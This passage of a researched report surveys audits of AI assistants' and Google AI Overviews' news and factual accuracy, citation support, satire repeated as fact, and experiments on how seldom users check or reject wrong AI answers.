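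In a third case involving satire, Radio France asked Perplexity why people hate Tesla. The answer was otherwise factual, but it included a claim from a satirical column that arriving in a Tesla at a "left-wing" family dinner can now provoke hostility, and even shame in the owner. Satire like this is harder to spot than advice to eat rocks, because a good satirical column exaggerates something readers recognise, and a short paraphrase can lose the exaggeration.

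The EBU describes these three cases of satire but gives no separate rate for them. Neither the 45% figure nor the 31% figure for sourcing measures how often answers present jokes as fact. Dividing three by 3,062 wouldn't give that rate either, because the EBU picked its examples to illustrate kinds of error and may have left out other cases. Few of the questions invited a satirical answer.

### Opinions that lose their speaker

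Opinions also need a label, usually the speaker's name. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion document, includes failure to signpost opinion among its categories of error. When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history". Its source was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra. Copilot also gave Radio-Canada the White House's explanation of how it had calculated Trump's tariffs as undisputed fact, although several economists had challenged it.

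The toolkit lists misleading attribution as a separate category. A Gemini answer to Sweden's SVT included the claim that "critics, including SVT" argued that Viktor Orbán had undermined Hungary's democratic institutions, when SVT had only reported what others thought. Copilot credited Germany's ZDF with an analysis linking climate change to the risk of fire around Los Angeles, but the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Readers then mistake one person's view for a newsroom's finding, and the newsroom appears to have taken a side.

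Gemini often named a broadcaster as its source without linking to the broadcaster's work. The journalists found this or a similar sourcing claim in 54% of its answers, and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. When Canada's CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini credited CBC News three times and gave five links, none of them to CBC. The EBU suggests that the request to use a particular broadcaster's sources may have led Gemini to name the broadcaster without actually using its work. If so, the wording of the test questions accounts for part of Gemini's 72%, and ordinary users would see the problem less often.

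The journalists didn't grade tone, so there is no rate for over-confident tone, the toolkit's category for wording likely to mislead people about how certain the facts are. In one of the stranger examples, Portugal's RTP asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Two had spent nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned. Gemini called the idea a misconception and suggested that the user might have got it from science fiction films.

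A BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled gaps with explanation where a good reporter would admit that the answer wasn't known. Assistants refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, down from 3% in an earlier BBC study. The EBU also cites NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, which found that the share of its questions chatbots left unanswered fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, as they adopted web search. This is consistent with the finding by Joren and colleagues that models abstain less when they have pages to read.

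More refusals would not necessarily have been better. Copilot told Norway's NRK that the Frosta case, in which a doctor was accused of abusing patients, was "off-limits". Yet the case was one of the country's biggest news stories, and many reliable reports were available.

### Whether the assistants had improved

According to Press Gazette, the BBC had asked the same four assistants 100 news questions in December 2024, again asking them to use BBC reporting. The BBC announced in February 2025 that 51% of the answers had significant issues. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors. Digital Content Next (2025) reports that 91% of all answers had at least a minor problem.

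The drop from 51% to 45% isn't a measure of progress, because the second figure covers many more broadcasters and languages. A fairer comparison uses only the answers that the BBC graded:

| Significant issues in the BBC's answers | December 2024 (362 answers) | May–June 2025 (237 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion given as fact | 12% | 3% |

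The overall improvement is too large to be chance in samples of this size, if each answer counts as independent. The improvement in accuracy could be chance. The progress is more impressive because the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second. But the second set of questions was probably easier, because the organisers had to coordinate 22 broadcasters and settle the questions further ahead, so fewer questions concerned stories that were still changing quickly.

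The EBU hoped to repeat the study on a rolling basis, but it doesn't seem to have published another round by the summer of 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a July report on an EBU event in Geneva, still quotes the 2025 figures.

### How much depends on the design

The graders didn't know which assistant had written each answer, but they knew it was an AI, so they may have looked harder for faults than they would in a colleague's work. Some could probably guess the assistant from its style, since Perplexity sometimes attached 19 links to an answer. The study didn't include human-written answers graded by the same rules, so it can't show how much worse the assistants are than, say, a person's hurried news summary.

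Some newsrooms may also have graded more strictly than others. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across the 23 sets. Language can explain some of this range, because the assistants left out links less often in English. But the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW) also worked in English, and its *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) reports significant issues in 53% of answers. The BBC's figure was 37%. The two sets weren't identical, because the BBC's figure includes its local questions and each broadcaster asked for its own sources. Still, the 16-point gap suggests that the graders' judgement or the broadcaster's website affected the result. The EBU doesn't report how often two journalists agreed about the same answer.

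The broadcasters also have an interest in the result. They want more control over how AI companies use their work, more prominent links and stricter enforcement by regulators, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the media companies suing OpenAI over copyright. As a precaution, project teams at each broadcaster checked that clear evidence supported every significant issue. This probably lowered the total, because such a check mainly removes doubtful complaints and would rarely add a fault that the first grader had missed. The broadcasters' interest is a better reason to distrust the exact percentages than the individual examples, many of which anyone can compare with the cited page.

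The choice of questions matters at least as much. The questions came from real searches and weren't designed to trick the assistants, but they were all about the news. Not counting sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A list with more questions like the World Cup one would have produced a much lower average. The results therefore don't apply to AI search in general, and they exclude Google's AI Overviews, which often didn't appear for these questions.

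The models tested are also out of date, so the percentages only describe the assistants as they were in mid-2025. ChatGPT's free version used GPT-4o during the test and had moved to GPT-5 before the study came out, while Gemini was still using 2.5 Flash.

The companies said little in response, and none of the statements described here mentions satire. Reuters had asked them for comment when it published *New research shows, AI assistants make widespread errors about news* (2025), which reported their earlier positions. Google had welcomed feedback on Gemini, and OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were trying to reduce hallucinations. Perplexity's website gave a factual accuracy of 93.9% for one of its "Deep Research" modes, but the broadcasters had tested the free default mode. After the first BBC study, an OpenAI spokesperson had told the BBC that the company helped 300 million weekly users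 find quality content through summaries, quotes and clear links, and had worked with partners to make its citations more accurate.

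## Audits of Google's AI Overviews

The broadcasters' study left out AI Overviews, although far more people see them than use most chatbots. In 2026, several teams each tested them with thousands of searches. Most of these audits checked whether an overview was correct, whether the linked pages supported it, or both.

### Oumi's test for The New York Times

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure how accurate the overviews are. Oumi put questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, to Google in October 2025 and again in February 2026. In between, Google upgraded the model behind the overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Each round had 4,326 searches, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article from April 2026. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but so did the share of correct answers whose links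 didn't fully support them, from 37% to 56%.

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the method. A program ran each search, took a screenshot of the overview and converted it to text. Many of Google's links open a page at a specific passage, and the program collected those passages. GPT-5 then compared the overview with SimpleQA's answer, and HallOumi++, a model Oumi built for this kind of checking, judged whether the passages supported each claim. An overview with even one unsupported claim counted as not fully supported.

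The wrong answers had different causes. Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but it was 1986. The answer linked to a Facebook post that didn't mention the opening, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years, so the error may have come from the sources. In another case, the overview stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, even though it linked to the organization's website, which lists him. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an answer that gave the correct age at which Dick Drago died but the wrong date.

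### More right answers, fewer that the links support

The Times's percentages give these results for every 100 overviews:

| Overview | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported by its links | 54 | 40 |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 31 | 51 |
| Wrong | 15 | 9 |

The February figure in the first row is 0.91 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.40. Google gave six more right answers per hundred, but a reader could fully confirm 14 fewer.

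Both changes are possible at once because Oumi judged accuracy only on the fact the question asked for, but judged support on everything in the overview. Suppose someone asks when the footbridge opened. The older model answers "1934", and the council's page confirms it. The newer model answers "1934, when it replaced a ferry", but the page doesn't mention a ferry, so the answer is correct but not fully supported. Longer answers also have more chances to include an unsupported claim. If each claim has a 90% chance of being supported, an answer with three claims is fully supported about 73% of the time, and one with six claims about 53% of the time.

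A better model may also give more correct answers from its training alone. Webb suggests newer models that reason before answering may add more unsupported details. Oumi didn't test any of these explanations.

The 40% figure is a low estimate of how many answers a reader can check, because the links may support an answer's main fact even when they don't support another detail, such as the ferry. In the correct overviews from February, the links supported about two-thirds of the claims.

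The rise from 37% to 56% is also less certain than the rise in accuracy. According to Webb, both figures come from only the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews in both rounds, and they are shares of all answers, not just the correct ones. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. On the same questions, the share of overviews that were correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. This fall is probably not due to chance, but with so few questions its true size could be anywhere from about 3 to 25 percentage points. The February result is firmer because it covers all 1,609 overviews that Oumi could assess in that round. Of these, 91% were correct, and 39% were correct and fully supported.

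### Google's objections

Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes". Its first objection was that SimpleQA contains wrong answers. Google prefers its own version, which has about a quarter of the questions and whose answers have been checked. Errors in an answer key mostly cause a grader to mark right answers wrong, so the true error rate may be below 9%. Webb replies that a Gemini model's scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three points. Even a three-point correction would leave about 6% of the overviews wrong. It also wouldn't change the findings about links much, because HallOumi++ compared the claims with web pages rather than the answer key.

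The second objection, that SimpleQA doesn't reflect what people search for, is stronger. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, OpenAI designed the questions for models without web access and kept only those that at least one AI model had failed in a preliminary test. Ordinary factual searches are probably easier. But many searches ask for advice or an explanation, and a test of names and dates doesn't measure how often the answers to those are wrong.

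The Decoder also notes that Oumi didn't compare the overviews with ordinary search results. A person who clicked on the first link might have done better or worse than the overviews' 91%. In Google's own test, Gemini 3 without search gave incorrect information 28% of the time. The company says overviews are more accurate because they can draw on search results.

Other critics doubted that one AI system could reliably check another. Webb reports that a manual check of 25 correct overviews found very few mistakes by the checking model. The sample was small, and a later study found that an earlier public version of HallOumi was too strict.

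### Millions of errors an hour

The Times also reported that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. But this calculation assumes that every search produces an overview. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, puts the figure at up to 225 billion a year, which matches the same calculation if half of all searches produce an overview.

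The measured share of searches with overviews is much lower. An audit of trending searches found overviews on 13.7% of them, and PPC Land cites a figure of about 13% from Semrush, a marketing-data company. At 13.7%, the estimate falls to about 7 million wrong answers an hour. That is still a rough guess, because it applies an error rate from difficult trivia questions to every search with an overview, including those that don't ask for a fact.

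### One claim in nine

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) report the 13.7% figure in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Their searches were closer to real use than the questions in SimpleQA. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, they collected the searches that Google listed as trending in the United States and ran them in a fresh browser. This gave 55,393 searches, just over half about sport. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of the searches worded as questions and 9.5% of the others.

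The researchers used xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast to split each overview into claims that state one fact and make sense alone. A short overview about the NFL draft became 13 claims, such as the city and the starting time of the first round. Grok then compared each claim with the article text of all the pages the overview cited, apart from social media pages, and gave it one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
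|---|---|---|
| Clear | A page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | A page supports it in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages disagree | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. One overview stated that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, but according to its sources, the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. Another stated that the ticket company AXS was selling tickets for the Coachella festival, but none of the cited pages mentioned AXS.

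Two people checked 100 of Grok's labels and disagreed with two, which they found too generous. Missing evidence was a larger problem, because the researchers couldn't collect posts from sites such as Facebook and YouTube, and many of the claims labeled unsupported were in overviews that cited such posts. If the posts supported all of those claims, the rate of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%. Grok also wrongly labeled some weather forecasts as unsupported because the pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

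The credibility of a cited site had little to do with whether the overview reported it accurately. Citing better sources would therefore reduce errors that come from the sources, but it might not reduce claims that the sources don't support.

An error can be hard to reproduce because the overview for a given search changes over time. In the study, when the same search produced overviews on different days, the text was identical in only 0.06% of comparisons, and the cited pages usually changed too.

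### Why Oumi's figure is higher

Oumi's 56% and the 11% in Xu and colleagues' study count different things. The first is the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim, and the second is the share of claims. Oumi's figure for claims is 33%:

| | Oumi, February 2026 | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | Difficult factual questions | Trending searches |
| Text used for checking | The linked fragments | Article text of the cited pages |
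| Claims per overview | About 3 | About 13 |
| Unsupported claims | 33% | 11% |
| Overviews with every claim supported | 39% (and correct) | 42% |

The choice of which text to check probably explains much of the remaining gap. If a page gives the opening date in its first paragraph and the designer's name in its tenth, a link to the first paragraph doesn't support a claim about the designer, but the whole page does. Oumi's test is closer to what a reader sees right after clicking, and the other test is closer to what a patient reader could find. The choice of questions also matters, because pages about yesterday's match are much easier to find than pages about an obscure prize.

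The apparent agreement in the last row partly reflects the length of the answers. The overviews in Xu and colleagues' study had a lower rate of unsupported claims but made about four times as many claims each. If the unsupported claims had been spread evenly, only about 22% of overviews would have been free of them. The actual figure was 42% because these claims were concentrated in some of the overviews.

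### Accuracy and support in health answers

In a newer audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) compared accuracy and support in the same overviews. They ran 3,611 health questions through Google in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians have listed what a good answer to each question should include and avoid. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions, which were much longer than ordinary searches, averaging 44 words.

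The researchers used the public version of HallOumi, which classified 47% of the statements it could check as supported by the cited pages. People who reviewed 100 of these classifications were more lenient, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 57%, with a plausible range from 45% to 69%. A further fifth of all statements were factual claims with no link. In one case, when a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

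In Xu and colleagues' audit, health had the highest share of supported claims of any subject, at 95%. That figure comes from only 74 overviews for trending searches, and a stricter checker judged the HealthBench answers. Support also fell somewhat as questions became more complex. The result for short health searches therefore doesn't show that Google's links are reliable when someone describes their symptoms at length.

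To measure accuracy, Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the physicians' lists. The overviews earned 54% of the available accuracy points, losing points mostly for omissions rather than errors. But for 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, and 22% of the overviews for those questions contained at least one such claim.

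The correlation between accuracy and support was 0.01, which means there was practically no relationship. Overviews without any links scored about as well as those with links on accuracy and completeness combined. The researchers offer three possible reasons:

- The web pages may be out of date or differ from the advice physicians agree on, so following them closely doesn't help.
- Gemini may answer mostly from its training.
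- The system may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards.

The second and third reasons would also explain how accuracy could improve in Oumi's test while support got worse. The researchers couldn't tell which reason was correct. Measurement error may also have hidden a weak relationship, because AI models graded both accuracy and support, and only half the statements could be checked. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.06, with shorter questions.

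### Whether the source suits the question

A page can support a claim but be a poor source for it. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Verified Misguidance* for ten models with web search from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. They didn't test AI Overviews. They asked each model 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and could evaluate 761,495 of the resulting citations.

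Experts had rated how well each type of source suits each subject, so a personal blog could be acceptable for cooking but not for medicine. By this standard, 27.1% of the citations were to unsuitable sources. Separately, 30.6% of the citations seriously misrepresented the cited page or attributed something to it that it didn't contain.

Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other:

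| Model | Unsuitable source | Source misrepresented |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.0% | 42.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 30.1% | 12.3% |

Models from the same company had similar results, so the ten models amount to little more than five independent cases. That is too few to show the trade-off Seo and colleagues describe, in which improving one measure makes the other worse. Perplexity's reasoning model misrepresented its sources about half as often as its standard model did, and the two models' sources were almost equally suitable.

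All ten models reached the same conclusion on one question about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs that mostly didn't support their answers. A reader would have to open the links to notice the difference.

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) checked both whether chat assistants cite reputable sources and whether those sources support the answers. They gave ChatGPT (with GPT-4o and then GPT-5), Perplexity and Qwen Chat 100 claims that fact-checkers had already examined, on subjects such as vaccines and the war in Ukraine. Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the rated sources had a poor reputation for accuracy, and the cited pages supported 74% to 86% of the factual claims in the answers.

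These low figures don't show how often a planted page would succeed. Fact-checkers had written about every claim, so the searches weren't data voids. The researchers also left unrated websites out of the calculation, which would exclude a little-known personal site like the one where Germain published his hot-dog ranking.

### Satire in the audits

None of these audits gives a separate rate for satire or hoaxes. Vykopal and colleagues came closest, because their database has a "satire" category, but they counted satire sites together with other low-credibility sources and reported only the total. Seo and colleagues left out entertainment communities when they chose their questions.

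Checks for support can count a repeated joke as a success. Xu and colleagues' method would label the advice to eat rocks "clear", because ResFrac's page supports it. The 11% includes only claims that the pages don't support, so it leaves out source errors of this kind and doesn't show how common they could be. Oumi's accuracy test could catch such an error only if a SimpleQA question led to a joke that answered it wrongly.

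Two other audits covered specific kinds of dubious content. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Ramsay, 2026) presents research by Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, who collected overviews about two conspiracy theories in January 2026. The overviews rarely mentioned the older theory, that aircraft trails are secret weather modification, and generally rejected it when they did. The newer theory is that "15-minute cities", a plan to put shops and services within a short walk, are a plot to control residents. On this topic, 12.5% of overviews presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Google replied that overviews try to match web content to the words of the search.

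*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) used Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, to check pages cited by four AI search engines and found that about 16% were AI-generated. Researchers could similarly count the satirical pages cited, but a list of known satire sites would miss ResFrac's copy and Cwmbran Life's prank.

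## How seldom readers notice

In 2026, Justin Elliott, a reporter at the American investigative newsroom ProPublica, was preparing a story about John Calce, a Texas businessman who had tried for years to fund an oil refinery. Elliott and his colleagues had read old lawsuits, property records and company filings, and believed Calce was struggling to raise money for even one project. Shortly before publication, they looked up another company he had incorporated, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. According to its website, it had more than 850 employees and could store 28 million barrels of oil at six sites around the world. In *How Google And AI Nearly Made A Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026), Elliott recalls "a brief flash of panic" that they had missed a major business.

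A Google search for the company's name produced a long AI Overview that seemed to confirm the business was real. Elliott also searched for an industry award that the company claimed on its website to have won. The overview listed the company among the award's notable recent recipients, "recognized for their rapid expansion". The company exists as a legal entity, but everything on the website appears to be fictional.

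The answer about the award was believable because Elliott had searched for the award, not the company, so it looked like separate confirmation. Google hasn't disclosed the claim's source, but it was most likely the company's website. If so, Google presented the company's own boast as if it were outside evidence, much as it did with Daejon Love's posts when it called him a 49ers player.

The website caused the panic, though, and the overviews may have added little to it. Elliott describes the overviews only after explaining how he and his colleagues exposed the site. They found no trace of its executives online, and the links to their LinkedIn profiles were dead. Other web pages listed the company's Texas phone numbers as those of a baklava caterer, a taxi service and an OB-GYN office. They couldn't reach anyone on those numbers or on the ones for the Netherlands, Singapore and China. The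 site's code contained a leftover message, "You can request it in your next prompt!", and its domain record led to Hostinger, which sells an AI website builder for $2.99 a month.

Comparing the overview with its links would not have exposed this error if one of them led to the company's website, which made the same claims. Elliott had to look for evidence from sources the website's author didn't control. He also knew enough about Calce to find 850 employees surprising, and his story depended on the facts. A job applicant looking up the company would probably have had no such reason for doubt.

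Nobody has established who made the website or why. A lawyer for Calce's refinery company told Hostinger that the company had no connection with the site, and Hostinger took the site down after ProPublica got in touch. Google replied that there might not be high-quality information for uncommon searches like these, which describes a data void.

### One visit in a hundred

Most readers don't even open a linked page. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025, they made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. Users clicked a link in the summary on 1% of their visits to these pages:

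| What the user did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The app recorded the addresses people visited, but not what Google showed them. Between 7 and 17 April, Pew therefore repeated every search and saved the results, including up to three links from each summary. Pew counted a click if the next address the person visited in March matched a saved link.

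This method misses clicks on a fourth link and on links that Google had replaced by April. The replaced links could account for many missed clicks, because Xu and colleagues found that an overview's cited pages usually changed from one day to another. Pew may also have counted too many clicks, because it credited the summary with any click on a link that also appeared among the ordinary results. The true rate may therefore differ from 1%, but it would have to be many times higher for checking to be common.

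The table doesn't prove that summaries stop people from clicking, because the type of search may also matter. Searches that begin with words like "who" or "why" produced a summary 60% of the time, compared with 8% for searches of one or two words. Someone who asks a short factual question may not need to open another page, with or without a summary.

A click rate is also only loosely related to how often people notice errors. A reader can reject advice to eat rocks without clicking on anything, or check an answer with a second search or on a site they already trust. Pew put those actions in other categories. People who do click may want to read more or buy something.

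The 1% limits how many errors people can catch by opening the links. Oumi found a 9% error rate on difficult factual questions. At that rate, 90 of every 1,000 Google overviews would be wrong, and if people click equally often on right and wrong answers, a reader would open a link in about one of those 90. That reader could catch the error only if the linked page revealed it. Ben Black's own page about the Cwmbran roundabouts has an April Fools notice, but a reader who reached AOL's version would find a news story that agreed with the overview.

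### Links that reassure without being opened

A link can influence readers who never click it. In March and April 2024, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) showed 4,927 US adults nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the study used the average of these ratings as its measure of trust.

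One group saw only the text of the answers. Other groups saw the same text with something added, which changed trust by these amounts:

| Addition to the answer | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Links to sources | +0.09 |
| Coloured marks on well-supported and doubtful statements | −0.16 |
| The percentage of users who found such answers helpful | +0.02 |
| A general explanation of overviews, with their limitations | −0.01 |

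Only the links and the coloured marks had statistically reliable effects. The links' effect was small, less than a tenth of the usual spread in the ratings.

For seven of the nine answers, the researchers also prepared a second version in which one link was dead or led to an irrelevant page. Participants trusted these versions only 0.02 points less, a difference that could easily be chance. Given the size of the experiment, the real drop is unlikely to be more than about 0.05 points. Participants spent the most time on the first answer they saw, but a bad link there didn't lower their trust either.

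The researchers left the other two answers out of this comparison because both were wrong even before any changes. One recommended a vaccine booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26, although the cited article gave a much wider age range. The other answered a search about government policy to fight inflation. Google suggested increasing government spending and cutting taxes, which fight deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Participants who saw this answer with its links trusted it significantly more than those who saw it without them, although the article's title pointed to the mistake. Links made no significant difference to trust in the vaccine answer.

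In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants each typed about ten questions of their own into a website in March 2024. The website passed the questions to GPT-4 and displayed up to three sentences of each reply, with no links, one link or five, depending on the participant's group. On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 without links, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one link and five was not significant.

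GPT-4 wrote its reply first, and the website then searched Google for pages that resembled it, so none of these links was a source for the answer. For some participants, the website replaced these pages with random ones from other people's questions. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random links than with relevant ones, after adjusting for differences such as age and education.

That gap probably doesn't show that people notice bad links. The links appeared as small numbers, and participants could see an address only by moving the mouse over one. They did this for 9.8% of the answers that had links. In the other 90%, random and relevant links looked the same. Participants who did look at random links rated those answers 7.55 on average, which is too small a drop, in too few answers, to account for the whole gap. The statistical analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as if they came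 from ten different people, which makes a chance difference between groups look more meaningful than it is.

### Deliberately wrong answers

A more direct test is to have an AI assistant give wrong answers and count how often people reject them. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) did this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10.

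In the first of three experiments, 359 people solved seven puzzles in a laboratory. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

| | No assistant | Assistant set to be right | Assistant set to be wrong |
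|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Followed the assistant after consulting it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants with access to the assistant were also more confident (77% on average, compared with 65% for those working alone), although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when it happened to give them more wrong answers.

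The 79.8% overstates how often the assistant misled people, because many would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in correct answers, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better measure, but it includes puzzles for which participants didn't consult the assistant. They consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong. If it had no effect on the others, correct answers fell by about 27 percentage points on the puzzles where they did consult it (14.3 ÷ 0.528).

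These were reasoning puzzles, and errors in web search answers are probably harder to catch. A puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, so anyone who doubts the assistant can work out the answer, whereas a reader can't work out how many roundabouts Cwmbran has by reasoning alone. On the other hand, people in a laboratory have little reason to care whether a ball costs 5 cents or 10, and might be more careful with a question about their health.

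AI advice may also make people less willing to admit they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. Joren and colleagues found a similar effect in language models given web pages to read.

### Why a false answer looks like a true one

Readers of a satirical article have many clues besides its claims, such as the site's name, the other headlines and the way the joke gets more extreme. An AI summary is usually too short to preserve many of these clues. The typical summary in Pew Research Center's data had 67 words, less than half the length of the paragraph on ResFrac's website. A summary of satire also has the same typeface, layout and even tone as a summary of a government report.

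The remaining clue is whether the claim is plausible, which depends on what the reader already knows. Almost everyone knows that people shouldn't eat rocks, but hardly anyone outside Cwmbran knows whether the town holds a record for roundabouts, and those who do have little reason to search for it. The people most likely to see a false answer are therefore often the least able to recognise that it is false.

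Explicit warnings could make up for the missing clues, but in the test by Guerra and colleagues, only about a quarter of the answers that repeated planted material included a warning.

The links don't help much unless the reader opens them, as with the fish oil answers that agreed but cited very different sources. In the same study, Seo and colleagues found that most citations supported the claim either fully or not at all. This suggests that a reader who opened the cited pages could spot many bad citations fairly easily, because nothing there would resemble the claim.

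Even a reader who finds a mismatch may not know what went wrong. Chen and colleagues note that users can't tell whether the page, the retrieval or the model is at fault. For example, a publisher might have corrected the page after the AI service stored it, or the reader might have overlooked the relevant sentence. A reader who isn't sure may trust the answer anyway.

### Readers who check and warnings that work

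Rewards and feedback can make people more careful. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 450 participants, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for participants without rewards or feedback. They also accepted its correct answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

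The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it's unclear which of them helped. Ordinary searches rarely provide either. A person who reads that Cwmbran holds a world record and repeats it to a friend will probably never find out that it was a joke. Time pressure also made corrections less common. With a 30-second limit for each puzzle, participants who consulted the assistant and got a wrong answer replaced it with the right one only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than without the limit.

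Li and Aral's coloured marks are evidence that warnings can work. The researchers marked statements orange if they had found conflicting evidence online, and green if the statements had valid references. Some answers had both colours and others only orange. Participants trusted the orange-only versions 0.34 points less than the versions with both. Li and Aral report that both kinds of marking lowered trust, but if each kind made up about half of the marked answers, the orange-only versions accounted for nearly all of the average fall of 0.16 points.

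By contrast, the general explanation of overviews had no effect on average, although it mentioned that they could misrepresent facts. A warning about a particular sentence seems more useful than a notice that AI can make mistakes. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so the experiment doesn't show whether they doubted the right sentence. They also spent about five seconds less on marked answers, which suggests the marks didn't prompt them to investigate. A system can mark a false claim only if it has some evidence against it, which it often lacks in a data void.

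Some readers showed caution in other ways. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 42% of the participants who saw links looked at the address of at least one, with 58% doing so among those who saw five links and 25% among those who saw one. Most people who looked at an address did so for only some of their questions, so even a fairly careful reader may leave a given wrong answer unchecked. Looking at an address also takes much less work than reading the page.

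*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) studied how 192 people use language models in everyday life. Experiencing hallucinations had not made them distrust the models altogether. Their trust depended on such things as how risky an error seemed, how much was at stake and how well they knew the subject. This is a sensible way to use an unreliable tool, and it fits Elliott's behaviour before publication. But people can learn only from the errors they discover. Someone who has seen an AI system fail at arithmetic may distrust its sums and still believe what it says about local history.

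### Errors that nobody reports

An AI error becomes a known incident only if someone sees it, recognises it and makes it public. Black could recognise the joke because he had written it, but he came across the overview only by chance, five years later. Germain and Osmanovic Thunström also knew the claims were false because they had invented them.

This makes the public record a poor sample of all errors. Suppose each person who sees an error has a probability q of recognising and publicising it. If n people see the error independently, the chance that it becomes known is:

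P(known) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Perhaps one reader in 200 who sees absurd advice posts a screenshot of it. If 500 people see the advice, the chance that the error becomes known is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. For a plausible false claim about a small town, perhaps one reader in 100,000 recognises and reports the error, so the chance with 500 readers is about 0.5%.

If there are 10 absurd errors and 1,000 plausible ones, the public will hear of about nine absurd errors and five plausible ones. Absurd errors will make up nearly two-thirds of the known cases but only 1% of all errors. These numbers are invented, but any large difference in q will distort the record in the same way.

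The number of readers matters too. For a popular search, one careful reader can expose an error by alerting everyone else. An answer that only a dozen people see may disappear before anyone questions it, particularly since overviews change from day to day.

Publicity then changes the answers, as it did for the searches about rocks, hot dogs and bixonimania. These corrections mostly fix errors that people have already noticed. A journalist who repeats the famous searches a year later may find good answers and conclude that the problem is largely solved, even though less obvious errors remain.

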